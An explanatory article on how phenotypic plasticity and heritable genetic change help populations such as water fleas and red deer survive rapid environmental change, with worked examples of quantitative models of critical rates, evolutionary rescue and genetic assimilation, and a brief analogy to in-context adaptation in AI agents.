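# Phenotypic plasticity and heritable change in surviving rapid environmental change

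## What plastic and heritable change are

Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. Heritable change is a change in what descendants receive from their ancestors, so that they show a trait without experiencing the conditions that caused it. Either can help a population survive when its environment changes fast and its members cannot move somewhere better. Plasticity works within a lifetime, while heritable change takes generations, but both can produce the same visible change in a population's average traits.

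Felbrigg Hall Lake in Norfolk, England, is less than a metre deep, which leaves it exposed to changes in temperature. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, the region's average temperature rose by 1.15 °C and heat waves became three times as frequent. The lake holds a population of the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a crustacean a few millimetres long that mostly reproduces by cloning itself. Such a population can respond to the warming in two ways.

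Individual water fleas can become more tolerant of heat without any change in their genes. Burton, Lakka and Einum (2020), in *Acclimation capacity and rate change through life in the zooplankton Daphnia*, worked with copies of a single genotype from a Norwegian pond. They kept some animals at 17 °C and others at 28 °C, then moved each one into water at 37 °C, which is lethal, and timed how long it kept swimming. Among larger animals, those used to warm water lasted longer. Some of the 17 °C animals spent nine or ten hours overnight at 28 °C before the test, which brought them part of the way to the warm-water group's tolerance. Smaller animals had less tolerance to gain, but gained a larger share of it overnight.

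Heritable change alters what later generations inherit. Water fleas produce dormant eggs that sink into the mud and stay viable for decades, so the layers of a lake bed preserve genotypes from different periods. For *Rapid evolution of thermal tolerance in the water flea Daphnia*, Geerts, Vanoverbeke and colleagues (2015) hatched twelve genotypes from Felbrigg mud dated to 1955–1965 and twelve from 1995–2005, then heated the animals until they lost control of their movements. The recent genotypes tolerated higher temperatures. The team also put 150 clones into outdoor tanks, some at the ambient temperature and some 4 °C warmer. After two years, the clones hatched from the warm tanks had a heat limit 3.6 °C higher on average than those from the ambient tanks. That figure is based on twenty genotypes from four tanks, and the warming was sudden, unlike in a lake, so the direction of the change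 is more reliable than its exact size.

### The terms, worked through on one clone

An organism's genotype is the hereditary information it carries. Its phenotype is the set of traits it has, such as its size, its heat limit or the date on which it breeds. A reaction norm describes how the trait a genotype produces varies with the environment. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) treats reaction norms as straight lines, though real ones need not be, and measures plasticity by the slope, b.

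Suppose a hypothetical clone has a heat limit of 35 °C in water at 18 °C and 36 °C in water at 22 °C. Its heat limit rises by 1 °C when the water is 4 °C warmer, so b is 0.25. Suppose also that greater heat tolerance has drawbacks, so each water temperature has an optimum heat limit, the one that gives the highest fitness, meaning the most surviving offspring. The environmental sensitivity of selection, B, is how far this optimum moves per unit of environmental change. In this example, we assume B is 0.5.

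| Water temperature | Optimum heat limit | Plastic clone (b = 0.25) | Fixed clone (b = 0) | Mutant of the plastic clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 35.0 °C | 35.0 °C | 35.0 °C | 36.0 °C |
| 20 °C | 36.0 °C | 35.5 °C | 35.0 °C | 36.5 °C |
| 22 °C | 37.0 °C | 36.0 °C | 35.0 °C | 37.0 °C |

A population's lag is the distance between its mean trait and the optimum. At 22 °C the fixed clone's population lags by two degrees and the plastic clone's by one, so plasticity halves the lag. The mutant's line has the same slope as the plastic clone's but sits one degree higher, so the mutant has no lag at 22 °C. It also keeps the extra degree in cool water, where it is wasted. Plastic change moves an organism along its line, while heritable change replaces the line with another. The new line can be steeper or flatter as well as higher or lower, because genotypes also differ in slope. Offspring inherit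 the capacity to adjust but not the adjustment itself, so plasticity can evolve like any other trait.

How fast selection can replace one line with another depends on how much of the variation among individuals passes to their young. Additive genetic variance is the part that does so dependably, because the effects of the genes simply add up, and it is what makes offspring resemble their parents. Heritability, written h², is additive genetic variance as a share of all the variation in the trait. A rule that breeders use turns it into a forecast:

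response per generation = h² × selection differential

The selection differential is the difference between the parents' average trait value, weighted by how many young each parent leaves, and the population's average before selection. If the successful parents have a heat limit one degree above the population's average and h² is 0.3, the next generation's average rises by 0.3 °C. That h² is plausible, since Geerts and colleagues estimated heritabilities of 0.24 and 0.33 for heat tolerance in the old and recent Felbrigg animals. At that rate, closing a lag of one degree would take at least four generations, and in practice it would take more because selection weakens as the population nears the optimum.

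How long four generations take depends on the species' generation time, which is the average age of the parents of a set of newborns. Water fleas in a laboratory go through seven generations in about three months, whereas red deer need about eight years for one.

A population with a large enough lag shrinks because its members leave fewer than one surviving offspring each. Evolutionary rescue is the recovery, through heritable change, of a population that would otherwise have died out. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, describe the aftermath of a sudden change as a race between adaptation and extinction. They stress that evolution depends on how individuals do relative to one another, while survival depends on how many offspring they leave in absolute terms, so a population can evolve quickly and still die out. Demonstrating rescue also requires showing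 that the population would have died out without the heritable change. The Felbrigg water fleas evolved, but nobody has shown that the genotypes of the 1960s would have died out in the lake of the 2000s, so theirs is not a demonstrated rescue.

### Telling the two apart

Most records of wild populations consist of averages, such as when birds lay or how large fish are. An average can change because genes changed, because individuals adjusted, or both. Merilä and Hendry (2014), in *Climate change, adaptation, and phenotypic plasticity*, argue that researchers have too often attributed such changes to evolution because they seemed to make sense. The change also need not be useful. New Zealand's red-billed gulls became smaller as the climate warmed, which fits the textbook expectation that animals are smaller in warmer climates, but the evidence suggested that the shrinkage was a plastic response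 to stress. Merilä and Hendry object equally to assuming plasticity until someone proves genetic change. Often nobody has tested for genetic change, so how much each contributed is unknown.

The cleanest way to tell heritable differences from plastic ones is a common-garden experiment. Researchers raise organisms from different populations or periods in the same conditions, and any difference that persists must be inherited. A mother's experiences can also affect her offspring, so careful experimenters wait for that effect to fade. Zhang, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Thermal evolution offsets the elevated toxicity of a contaminant under warming*, kept Felbrigg clones in identical conditions for seven generations before testing them.

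An experiment with clones can measure both plastic and heritable change. Cuenca Cambronero, Beasley and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of thermal tolerance in multifarious environments*, raised thirty genotypes from three periods in a Danish lake's history at both 18 °C and 24 °C. Differences within a genotype between the two temperatures show plasticity, and differences between genotypes from different periods at the same temperature show heritable change. When warming was the only stress, the heat limit had evolved, while body size, haemoglobin and the proteins that protect cells from heat responded plastically. These results did not predict the response when the team also added an insecticide or changed the food supply. Common-garden experiments in general have this weakness. Genotypes that look alike in one garden may differ in another, so finding no difference does not rule out genetic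 change. The method also requires organisms from the past, and few species leave living eggs or seeds behind.

Researchers can detect plasticity in long-lived, individually recognisable animals by measuring the same animal repeatedly. A bird keeps its genotype for life, so if the same female lays earlier in warm springs than in cold ones, the difference is plastic. Researchers can then test whether the same response in every female would be large enough to explain the population's trend. A match shows that plasticity could have produced the trend, but does not rule out that evolution contributed.

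Researchers who know how animals are related can use a statistical method called the "animal model" to estimate each animal's breeding value, which is its genetic merit for a trait as judged from its relatives' traits. They can then check whether the average breeding value changes over the years. On the Scottish island of Rum, red deer gave birth 12.3 days earlier at the end of a 45-year study than at the beginning. Bonnet, Morrissey and colleagues (2019), in *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date*, estimated how much different causes contributed to this shift. Heritability was 0.17 and the selection differential was 1.37 days, giving a predicted genetic change of roughly a quarter of a day per generation, or 1.45 days over the whole study. The estimated trend in breeding values was 2.1 days, which is compatible with that prediction. Plastic responses to autumn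 temperature contributed an estimated 1.4 days, and about five days remained unexplained.

All of these estimates are imprecise. The interval around the genetic share runs from 4.5 days earlier to 0.7 days later, and in 9% of simulations chance alone produced an advance as large. Evolution probably contributed, but the 12.3-day figure alone doesn't show whether it did or by how much.

Genetic change can also accompany change in one trait but not another within the same population. Hermit thrushes, a North American songbird, have developed shorter legs and smaller bills over four decades. *Genetic and morphological shifts associated with climate change in a migratory bird* reports that genetic variants associated with bill size also shifted, while those associated with body size did not. Even an average that has not changed needs checking, since a genetic increase and a plastic decrease could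 cancel out. *Maternal effects do not resolve the paradox of stasis in birth weight* reports a search for this in red deer calves, whose birth weight had not changed in 47 years. Their breeding values showed no clear trend either.

### Kinds of plasticity, and cases in between

The water fleas' overnight adjustment is an example of acclimation, or reversible plasticity, a change that an organism can undo when conditions return to what they were. People also acclimate when they make more red blood cells where oxygen is thin, and learning is a form of plasticity too. Developmental plasticity sends a growing organism down one of several paths, often permanently. Stollewerk, Kratina and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity in climate change responses*, give the example of butterflies whose wing colours depend on the season in which they develop. A butterfly cannot change its wing colours later,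 so its development has to anticipate the coming weather from a cue, the signal that an organism uses to decide how to adjust. Stollewerk and colleagues hypothesise that climate change will erode irreversible and anticipatory responses in particular.

Parental effects and epigenetic inheritance fall between plastic and heritable change. In a parental effect, the parent's experience alters the offspring. Water fleas that detect the chemical traces of a predator produce young with defensive structures, and aphids threatened by ladybirds produce young with wings. In epigenetic inheritance, parents pass on chemical marks on DNA, or on the proteins that package it, which change how active a gene is without changing its sequence. By the definition given at the start, both count as heritable for as long as they last, because the offspring show the trait without having met the predator or the heat.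 They often last only one or a few generations, so Zhang and colleagues could hope to clear them by waiting, whereas a changed gene stays until another mutation or selection removes it.

These cases resemble Lamarckian inheritance, the passing to descendants of changes acquired during a lifetime, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. Ordinary genetic inheritance does not work that way. The tolerance a water flea gains from a night at 28 °C does not alter the genes in its eggs to match. Plasticity can still influence evolution less directly. In genetic assimilation, a fixed response that needs no trigger replaces a plastic one. In the Baldwin effect, learning influences which genetic variants selection favours, although what was learned is not inherited.

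The same distinction applies to AI agents. A language model's weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine what text it produces from the text it receives. Its context is the text available to it at a given moment, and the prompt is the part of the context that gives it instructions. The scaffold, or harness, is the code, tools and instructions around the model that make it an agent. A run is one stretch of work from a starting prompt to the end of the task. Text that arrives during a run can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. This in-context adaptation corresponds to plasticity. Changing the weights, prompt or code from which later copies start corresponds to heritable change, and the chain of copies is a lineage, like successive generations of water fleas.

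### Two claims about survival

Biologists commonly hold that plasticity can keep a population alive until heritable change catches up. *Phenotypic plasticity underlies seasonal and latitudinal variation in thermal tolerance*, a paper on a native bee, states that plastic responses may be critical in the short term, while genetic change will probably drive adaptation in the long term. However, a population that has already adjusted through plasticity is under weaker selection and so evolves more slowly. In the model of Chevin and colleagues, plasticity more than makes up for this by reducing how far the population's traits lag behind the changing environment. It therefore raises the critical rate of environmental change, the fastest sustained change that a population can survive indefinitely, unless plasticity itself reduces fitness too much. Their model holds genetic variance constant. *Evolution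 of species' range and niche in changing environments* lets the variance evolve too, and finds that the benefit of plasticity under steady change over time then largely cancels out.

The other claim is that plasticity can fail outside the conditions that shaped it. According to *Embryonic thermal environments drive plasticity in gene expression*, plasticity can do harm when an animal develops in one environment and lives as an adult in another. Kopp and Matuszewski list a related prediction that strong plasticity raises the risk of extinction when cues are unreliable. If the invented clone's ancestors lived in water between 18 and 22 °C, for example, selection had many generations to shape that part of the line. It never acted on the line at 30 °C, where the clone's heat limit might keep rising, level off or fall.

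## A steadily moving optimum: the model of Chevin, Lande and Mace

How long plasticity can help a population survive depends on how the environment changes. After a sudden shift, a population has to adapt to one new optimum, but under a steady trend, such as decades of warming, the optimum moves every generation and the population has to keep adapting for as long as the trend lasts. Chevin and colleagues modelled the steady case by adding a linear reaction norm with slope b to an earlier model by Michael Lynch and Russell Lande, which had no plasticity. Their main result is a formula for the critical rate of environmental change.

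The population in the model lives in one place and cannot leave. A single trait determines how well its members survive and reproduce. Chevin and colleagues ignore chance events, such as a run of bad winters, and hold genetic variance and plasticity constant.

### Deriving the critical rate

Let η be the rate of environmental change, for instance in degrees per year, and T the generation time. In one generation the environment changes by η × T, so the optimum moves by B × η × T. Plasticity shifts every individual's trait by b × η × T over the same period, with no genetic change at all. Evolution has to cover the rest:

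movement left to evolution = |B − b| × η × T

The bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, because a plastic response can be too large as well as too small.

Selection pulls the average trait towards the optimum, and it pulls harder the further away the average is. The strength of stabilising selection, γ, measures how steeply fitness falls with distance from the optimum. If σ² is the total variance in the trait, then h²σ² is its additive genetic variance, and

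genetic change per generation = h²σ² × γ × lag

This is the breeders' rule again, with σ² × γ × lag as the selection differential.

A well-adapted population starts with no lag, so at first selection hardly acts on its average and the optimum pulls away. Kopp and Matuszewski describe the population as slipping off the fitness peak. The widening lag strengthens selection until evolution exactly matches the movement left to it. From then on the population follows the optimum at a constant distance:

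steady lag = |B − b| × η × T / (γ × h²σ²)

Whether it survives there depends on its growth rate. A perfectly adapted population grows at the rate r_max, and a lag reduces this by γ × lag² / (2T). Growth falls to zero when the lag reaches √(2 × r_max × T / γ). The critical rate is the value of η that produces exactly this lag:

η_c = √(2 × r_max × γ / T) × h²σ² / |B − b|

Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, apply the same formula, without plasticity, to birds' laying dates. They halve its value because selection on laying date acts only through females.

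When the optimum moves faster than the critical rate, according to Kopp and Matuszewski, a population usually dies out because all its members, including the best adapted, have low fitness, not because it lacks genetic variation. Variation runs short only near the end, when the shrinking population loses it and the collapse speeds up.

### A worked example

Chevin and colleagues illustrate the model with r_max = 0.14, T = 1, γ = 1/51, B = 2, σ² = 1 and h² = 0.5. With these values, a perfectly adapted population grows by about 15% per generation. The trait is measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely individuals differ, and the population shrinks if its lag exceeds about 3.8 standard deviations. The table uses temperature as the environment and shows the effects of warming by 0.01 degrees per generation, along with the critical rate for each level of plasticity.

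| Plasticity (b) | Difference from B | Steady lag | Genetic change per generation | Growth rate | Critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.020 | 0.099 | 0.019 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 0.010 | 0.130 | 0.037 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.137 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 1 (too steep) | 1.02, ahead of the optimum | 0.010, backwards | 0.130 | 0.037 |

A slope of 3 is no better than a slope of 1. For every degree of warming, the optimum moves by two units and the plastic response moves the trait by three. The population overshoots the optimum, and evolution has to move the trait back by one unit per degree, the same distance it would have to move it forward if the slope were 1. A slope of 4 would be no better than having no plasticity, because the trait would overshoot by two units per degree.

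The population with b = 1 evolves half as fast as the one with b = 0, yet it grows faster and tolerates twice the rate of warming. It evolves more slowly only because it is closer to the optimum and so under weaker selection. As long as plasticity does not change the genetic variance, the two populations would evolve equally fast if they had the same lag, and both can sustain at most 0.037 units of genetic change per generation. The population with b = 0 needs all of this to track 0.019 degrees of warming per generation. The population with b = 1 needs only half as much genetic change per degree, so it can track twice the warming.

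The example's limit of 0.037 standard deviations per generation is consistent with other estimates. Kopp and Matuszewski conclude from a range of models that sustainable genetic change usually stays below 0.1. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (2025) also finds low limits and reports that they agree with data from wild populations. Because evolution is so limited, the critical rate can be raised mainly by reducing |B − b|. The gains also grow as b approaches B. In the table, the first whole unit of plasticity raises the critical rate by 0.019, and the next half unit by 0.037.

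Less intuitively, stronger stabilising selection also raises the critical rate, even though it increases the fitness lost at any given lag. A small lag produces strong selection towards the optimum when the fitness slope is steep, but on a gentle slope the population must fall far behind, losing much of its fitness, before evolution keeps pace. Kopp and Matuszewski call this a "slippery slope". They add that extremely strong selection is harmful too, because the ordinary spread of individuals around the average then lowers the population's fitness, so the critical rate peaks where selection is strong but not extreme.

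A longer generation time, T, lowers the critical rate directly. Long-lived species also tend to have a lower r_max, roughly in inverse proportion to T. Together, these effects mean that doubling the generation time about halves the rate of warming per year that a population can survive. The figures for thirteen bird species used in *Quantitative Assessment of the Importance of Phenotypic Plasticity in Adaptation* (Vedder, Bouwhuis and Sheldon, 2013) come close to this pattern.

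The critical rate applies to a trend that never ends, and the environment can change faster than this for a long time before the population starts to shrink. With the values above, if the environment warms at twice the critical rate for a population with no plasticity, the population's lag grows slowly and its growth rate stays positive for about 70 generations. If the same values applied to water fleas and red deer, that would be two or three years for the fleas and more than five centuries for the deer. So a population can be growing, and evolving in the right direction, while already on course for extinction. The delay can also save it if the trend stops in time. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2020), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XVII. Response to climate change*, point out that another century of climate change is only tens of generations for many organisms.

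### The costs of being plastic

So far we have assumed that plasticity does not itself reduce fitness. Chevin and colleagues distinguish two ways in which it might. A constitutive cost depends only on how plastic an organism is. It includes maintaining the physiological machinery for adjusting and gathering information about the environment, and it reduces fitness even when the organism has nothing to adjust to. An induced cost depends on how far the organism adjusts. It matters mainly for traits that can change repeatedly during a lifetime, such as a bird's breeding date, where each change may take energy from something else.

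A constitutive cost of plasticity lowers r_max, which lowers the critical rate, but plasticity also narrows the gap between b and B, which raises it. To see which effect is larger, suppose that the cost grows with the square of the slope, a form that Scheiner and colleagues also use, and that it reduces the growth rate of 0.14 by 0.07 × b².

| Plasticity (b) | r_max after the cost | Critical rate |
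|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.140 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | 0.123 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| 1.4 | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| 1.5 | below zero | none: the population shrinks even in a constant environment |

The best slope is now 1, half the slope of the optimum. Beyond that, increasing plasticity reduces growth by more than the better tracking adds.

A lower cost may not produce such a peak. With a cost of 0.02 × b², a slope of 1.5 still gives a critical rate of 0.061, and more plasticity keeps raising the critical rate up to b = B. With a cost of this shape, an intermediate slope is best only if the cost of perfect plasticity would prevent the population from maintaining itself even in a constant environment. Chevin and colleagues also find that an intermediate slope is best only when the cost is above a threshold. They expect an induced cost to have a similar effect when the environment changes at a constant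 rate.

Real costs are probably not close to such a threshold. Chevin and colleagues cite a review that found them to be possibly widespread but weak, and a decade later Scheiner and colleagues still saw little evidence of extensive costs. However, evidence is lacking for large mammals and trees, which depend most on plasticity because their generations are long, and Chevin and colleagues call for measurements in these organisms.

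### When the reaction norm is not a straight line

A straight reaction norm implies that every degree of warming produces the same plastic response, which Chevin and colleagues do not expect of real organisms. Many responses should level off, because traits such as body size and metabolic rate cannot rise or fall indefinitely. Others might become exaggerated in extreme conditions as the body loses control of its internal state. Biologists know little about either pattern because they mostly study plasticity within the conditions a species usually meets.

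In the example, a population with b = 1.5 can survive warming of 0.06 degrees per generation, since its critical rate is 0.074. If its plastic response then reaches a ceiling, b is effectively zero from that point and the critical rate drops to 0.019. The lag, already 3.1 standard deviations, passes 3.8 nine generations later, and the population starts to shrink. Plasticity had let the population survive warming at three times the rate it could have survived by evolution alone, and no one could have told this from its earlier growth.

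The preprint *Adaptive and non-adaptive plasticity in changing environments* describes simulations of reaction norms with such limits. The simulated individuals differed less in their traits than in their genotypes, so the limited plasticity hid some of their genetic differences.

Indirect evidence counts against the simplest version of the model. If reaction norms were straight and selection equally strong at all temperatures, performance would fall off symmetrically on either side of the best temperature. In cold-blooded animals it generally falls much more steeply on the hot side. Chevin and colleagues show that a plastic response that levels off or accelerates could cause this asymmetry, but so could selection that changes in strength with temperature, or an optimum that does not move in a straight line. Each would have different consequences in a warming climate. The formula is also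 hard to use because it requires B, and few researchers have measured how selection changes along a continuous environmental gradient.

### Nunney's opposite result

Nunney (2015), in *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, also modelled a steady trend and reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the formula. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2017), in *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV. Genetic assimilation, the Baldwin effect*, wrote that plasticity increased survival in his model, but in their 2020 paper they wrote that it decreased survival. The later description is right. Nunney found that natural selection favours plasticity that is not too costly, because it helps individuals in the short term, but that its spread raises the population's long-term risk of extinction unless very few genes determine the trait.

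Scheiner and colleagues attribute this to Nunney's assumptions that plasticity does not evolve and that its slope is always below the ideal one. Neither explanation seems sufficient, because Nunney himself describes plasticity as spreading through the population, and slopes of 1 and 1.5 both help in the example from Chevin and colleagues even though they are below the ideal.

A more likely reason is that, in Nunney's model, each genotype's plastic response starts from the environment in which that genotype does best. In the earlier example, the clone's optimum heat limit rises by half a degree for each degree of warming, and plasticity supplies half of that rise. In the model of Chevin and colleagues, a mutation that adds one degree to the heat limit makes the clone ideally suited to water at 22 °C instead of 18 °C, because plasticity adds a second degree. In Nunney's model, plasticity adds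 nothing at the genotype's own best temperature, so the same mutation suits the clone only to 20 °C.

On that assumption, evolution has to cover the optimum's entire movement, just as it would without plasticity. But plasticity still raises the fitness of poorly suited genotypes, which weakens selection between them. This is equivalent to lowering γ in the formula, and it puts the population on Kopp and Matuszewski's slippery slope. With b = 1 and B = 2, the critical rate would fall from 0.019 to 0.009 instead of rising to 0.037. This calculation illustrates only the direction of the effect, because Nunney's result also depends on the number of genes involved, which the formula leaves out.

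The claim that plasticity raises the critical rate therefore assumes that plasticity reduces fitness little, shifts the phenotype in the right direction, and adds to whatever evolution has already achieved. If a lineage that has evolved to suit warmer water can still adjust upwards from there by the full amount its ancestors could, but plasticity does not help it reach that point, plasticity may slow its adaptation.

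### Trends that speed up or slow down

The environment rarely changes at a constant rate. Greenspoon and Spencer (2021), in *Avoiding extinction under nonlinear environmental change*, kept the structure of the 2010 model and most of its numbers, but let the change speed up or slow down over 5,000 generations. For each average rate, they compared paths that ended at the same point, so only the timing differed. They counted a population as extinct if its size fell below one or if it was still declining at the end.

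Populations tolerated both accelerating and decelerating change less well than steady change with the same average rate. An uneven path must at some point move faster than its average, and populations are most at risk then. In the accelerating runs, the environment was changing at twice the average rate by the end. The decelerating runs were even more dangerous because the fastest change came at the start, with 14% of the total completed in the first hundred generations, compared with 2% under a steady trend.

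That ranking assumes the paths have the same average rate of change. When Greenspoon and Spencer gave them the same maximum rate instead, decelerating change was the safest. The average rate of warming is therefore a poor guide to whether a population is below its critical rate, and it understates the danger when warming is accelerating.

More genetic variance and more plasticity each helped on every path, but the benefit of genetic variance seemed to depend more on the shape of the path than the benefit of plasticity did. This fits the derivation, in which plasticity acts at once, whereas evolution speeds up only after a lag has built up. Greenspoon and Spencer conclude that having plenty of either matters even more when change is accelerating.

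Greenspoon and Spencer also modelled parental effects. When the environment changed smoothly, these worked almost as well as adjusting to current conditions, because each generation's environment closely resembled that of its parents. When they added random variation, parental effects did clearly worse, because the parents' conditions were a less reliable cue to those their offspring would face.

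### Later extensions

In the 2010 model, selection strengthens in proportion to the lag, so the lag always stabilizes, though possibly at a level too large for the population to survive. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, review more recent models with differently shaped fitness curves. If fitness flattens out far from the optimum, a population can lose a lot of fitness without coming under much stronger selection. It may then pass a tipping point beyond which the lag grows without limit. A population near such a point could be in more danger than the formula suggests.

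The best slope along a smooth trend is b = B, but random variation also changes which slope is best. Chevin and Bridle report that where conditions fluctuate, plasticity raises the risk of extinction when its slope is steeper or shallower than the environment's predictability justifies. Vedder and colleagues point out that evolution cannot follow fluctuations shorter than a generation, so a model without such fluctuations may underestimate the value of plasticity. Which effect matters more depends on how reliable the cue is.

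Other animals can be part of the environment that an individual responds to. Murray and colleagues extended the formula to birds in which a female's laying date depends on her mate's behaviour, such as when he starts defending a territory or bringing food, and that behaviour can also evolve. If warming favours earlier timing in both sexes, evolution in the males helps the laying date keep up with the optimum where females lay earlier in response to earlier males, and slows its shift where they lay later. From published estimates, they calculated the first kind of response in song sparrows and great tits and the second in common gulls, so a prediction that ignores males could be too pessimistic for some species and too optimistic for others.

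Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2025), in *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments*, modelled a population without plasticity that encounters two environments, such as summer and winter, only one of which changes over the years. If the population encounters the unchanging environment often enough, it can adapt to that one instead of following the change in the other, although being poorly suited to the changing environment still reduces its fitness. Close to the frequency at which this becomes possible, they found cases with a minimum survivable rate of change as well as a maximum. In these cases, the best compromise between the two environments first follows the moving optimum and then jumps back to the stationary one. A population that has kept up with slow change may then be too far from the new best compromise to survive, while one that lagged behind faster change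 is closer to it.

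## A sudden shift in conditions: how plasticity affects rescue

Some environmental changes are sudden. When seeds land on an island with a drier climate, or a farmer starts spraying a pesticide, the optimum jumps to a new value and stays there. Kopp and Matuszewski point out that under a steady trend, a population that has started to shrink gets no chance to catch up. After a single jump, a population can shrink for many generations and still recover if it evolves close enough to the new optimum before it dies out.

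The population from the previous section's worked example shows how much plasticity can change this race. Its growth rate per generation depends on its distance d from the optimum, in standard deviations of the trait:

growth rate = 0.14 − d²/102

Suppose the optimum jumps by 6 units, and individuals that develop in the new conditions adjust enough to cover part of that jump. The population shrinks while the remaining distance, d, is above 3.8. With the same heritability and strength of selection as before, evolution closes about 1% of the remaining distance in each generation.

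| Share of the jump covered by plasticity | Distance left | Growth rate at first | Generations of decline | Lowest population size | Generations until back to original size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −0.213 | 47 | 1.4% | 115 |
| A quarter | 4.5 | −0.059 | 18 | 61% | 38 |
| Half | 3 | +0.052 | 0 | no decline | 0 |

Covering a quarter of the jump makes so much difference because the loss of growth rises with the square of the distance. The population declines more slowly from the start and needs less further change before it can grow again. Whether a population survives a low point of 1.4% depends on its initial size. A population of 10,000 would fall to about 140, whereas a population of 50 would die out. With a quarter of the jump covered, the population of 50 would still have 30 members. Kopp and Matuszewski credit Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt with the general result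 that rescue after a sudden change requires a large enough initial population and a small enough initial mismatch.

As under a steady trend, the plastic population evolves more slowly at first, at 0.044 units per generation compared with 0.059 for the non-plastic population. It still gets within one unit of the optimum 30 generations earlier because it started closer.

### Waddington's fruit flies

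The table holds plasticity constant, so plastic adjustment continues to cover a quarter of the shift however long the population lives in the new conditions. The British biologist Conrad Waddington, who named genetic assimilation, expected plasticity to let a population survive the change and then be replaced by genetically fixed traits.

Waddington's best-known evidence came from fruit flies. He heated their pupae, and some of the adults lacked a crossvein, a short vein that connects two longer ones in the wing. He bred from the flies that had responded, heated their offspring too, and repeated this over many generations. Eventually some flies lacked the vein without having been heated. Exposure to ether made some embryos grow into flies with a second thorax, and after about 20 generations of selection, some flies grew one without ether.

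These results do not require Lamarckian inheritance, although they look like it. In *Genetic assimilation of an acquired character* (1953), Waddington started from the idea that natural selection channels development so that organs reliably turn out more or less normal. A strong shock pushes development out of its usual channel, and selection can then establish a new one.

A simpler explanation is that the trait has a threshold. Suppose many genes each add a little to a hidden score, and a fly loses the vein if its score passes 10. The average fly scores 6, and heat adds 4, so about half of the heated flies lose the vein and almost no unheated flies do. The heated flies that lose it are mostly those whose genes already gave them a high score. If breeding from them raises the average score to 10, about half of the flies lose the vein without heat.

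Heat still adds 4 in this example, so the flies' underlying plasticity has not changed. Selection has raised the reaction norm without flattening it. Scheiner and colleagues raise this objection in their 2017 paper. Waddington compared only two environments and recorded only whether the trait was present, so we cannot tell from his data whether the flies lost plasticity or the whole reaction norm shifted. Telling the two apart would require measurements at several temperatures, including some outside the range he used.

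Later experiments support the view that selection acted on existing genetic differences. The biologist Greg Gibson repeated the ether treatment and traced the flies' different responses to variants of a gene called Ubx, according to the University of Michigan's *Biologist discovers how regulatory genes keep us looking “normal”*. When he bred from the resistant flies instead, the abnormality became steadily rarer.

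Assimilation also occurs where there is little existing variation, so the matter is not entirely settled. In an experiment reported in *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (2025), researchers heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours and selected females that grew extra wing veins. They used four inbred lines and a mixed population of about 1,250 flies bred from them. The extra veins came to appear without heat in the inbred lines as well as in the mixed population. Geneticists who sequenced flies from such experiments have found many existing variants of small effect in some cases and new mutations in others. The heat apparently triggered some of these mutations.

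These experiments show that selection can make an induced trait independent of its trigger within some tens of generations. None of them tested survival. The experimenters chose which flies bred, and a missing vein does not help a fly cope with heat. Much later, modellers asked whether the same change happens in a population struggling to survive, and whether it happens soon enough to help it survive.

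### Lande's two phases

Russell Lande let plasticity itself evolve in his 2009 model of a sudden shift. As Ashander, Chevin and Baskett (2016), in *Predicting evolutionary rescue via evolving plasticity in stochastic environments*, restate it, each individual's trait is

trait = a + b × environment + chance variation

The environment is measured from its old average, which counts as zero. The slope of the reaction norm is b, and a is its height at that old average. Both vary genetically. In the old conditions, differences in slope hardly show, because each slope is multiplied by a number close to zero. Three degrees away, every difference in slope produces a difference in the trait three times as large. If the environment shifts by δ, the genetic variance in the trait becomes

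variance in height + δ² × variance in slope

The shift thus exposes variation that was hidden before, and exposes it when the population most needs it.

We can apply this to the population whose plasticity covers a quarter of the jump. In the earlier example, the optimum moved two units per degree, so a jump of 6 units corresponds to 3 degrees of warming and the average slope is 0.5. The variance in height is 0.5. If the variance in slope is 1/9, it contributes 9 × 1/9 = 1 after the shift, which triples the total variance to 1.5. Evolution now closes about 3% of the distance per generation instead of 1%, and the population falls to 85% of its original size instead of 61%. A population with no plasticity on average, but with the same variation in slope, would fall to 24% instead of 1.4%. These figures ignore a small loss of growth caused by individuals varying more around the average.

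Because two-thirds of the exposed variation lies in the slopes, evolution closes two-thirds of the gap by making the average slope steeper and one-third by raising the line. This is the rapid phase of Lande's model. In the much slower phase that follows, the average slope decreases again and the line rises to compensate.

| Stage | Average slope | Shift due to plasticity | Shift due to height | Total shift in the trait |
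|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the jump | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| End of the rapid phase | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
| End of the slow phase | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

The slow phase is slow because selection on the slope is weak. Once the average trait matches the optimum, a steep line and a gentler but higher one produce the same trait in average conditions, and differ only when conditions fluctuate. Lande assumed that conditions do fluctuate, and that the conditions in which an individual develops only partly predict those in which it has to survive. Individuals with a steep line therefore overreact to each fluctuation, and selection against this slight disadvantage gradually returns the slope to the value that suits the cue's reliability.

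Lande called the slow phase genetic assimilation, but plasticity does not disappear in his model. It rises far above its usual level and then falls back to it. The lasting change is in the height, so if the population in the table returned to its old environment at the end, its average trait would be 4.5 units above where it began.

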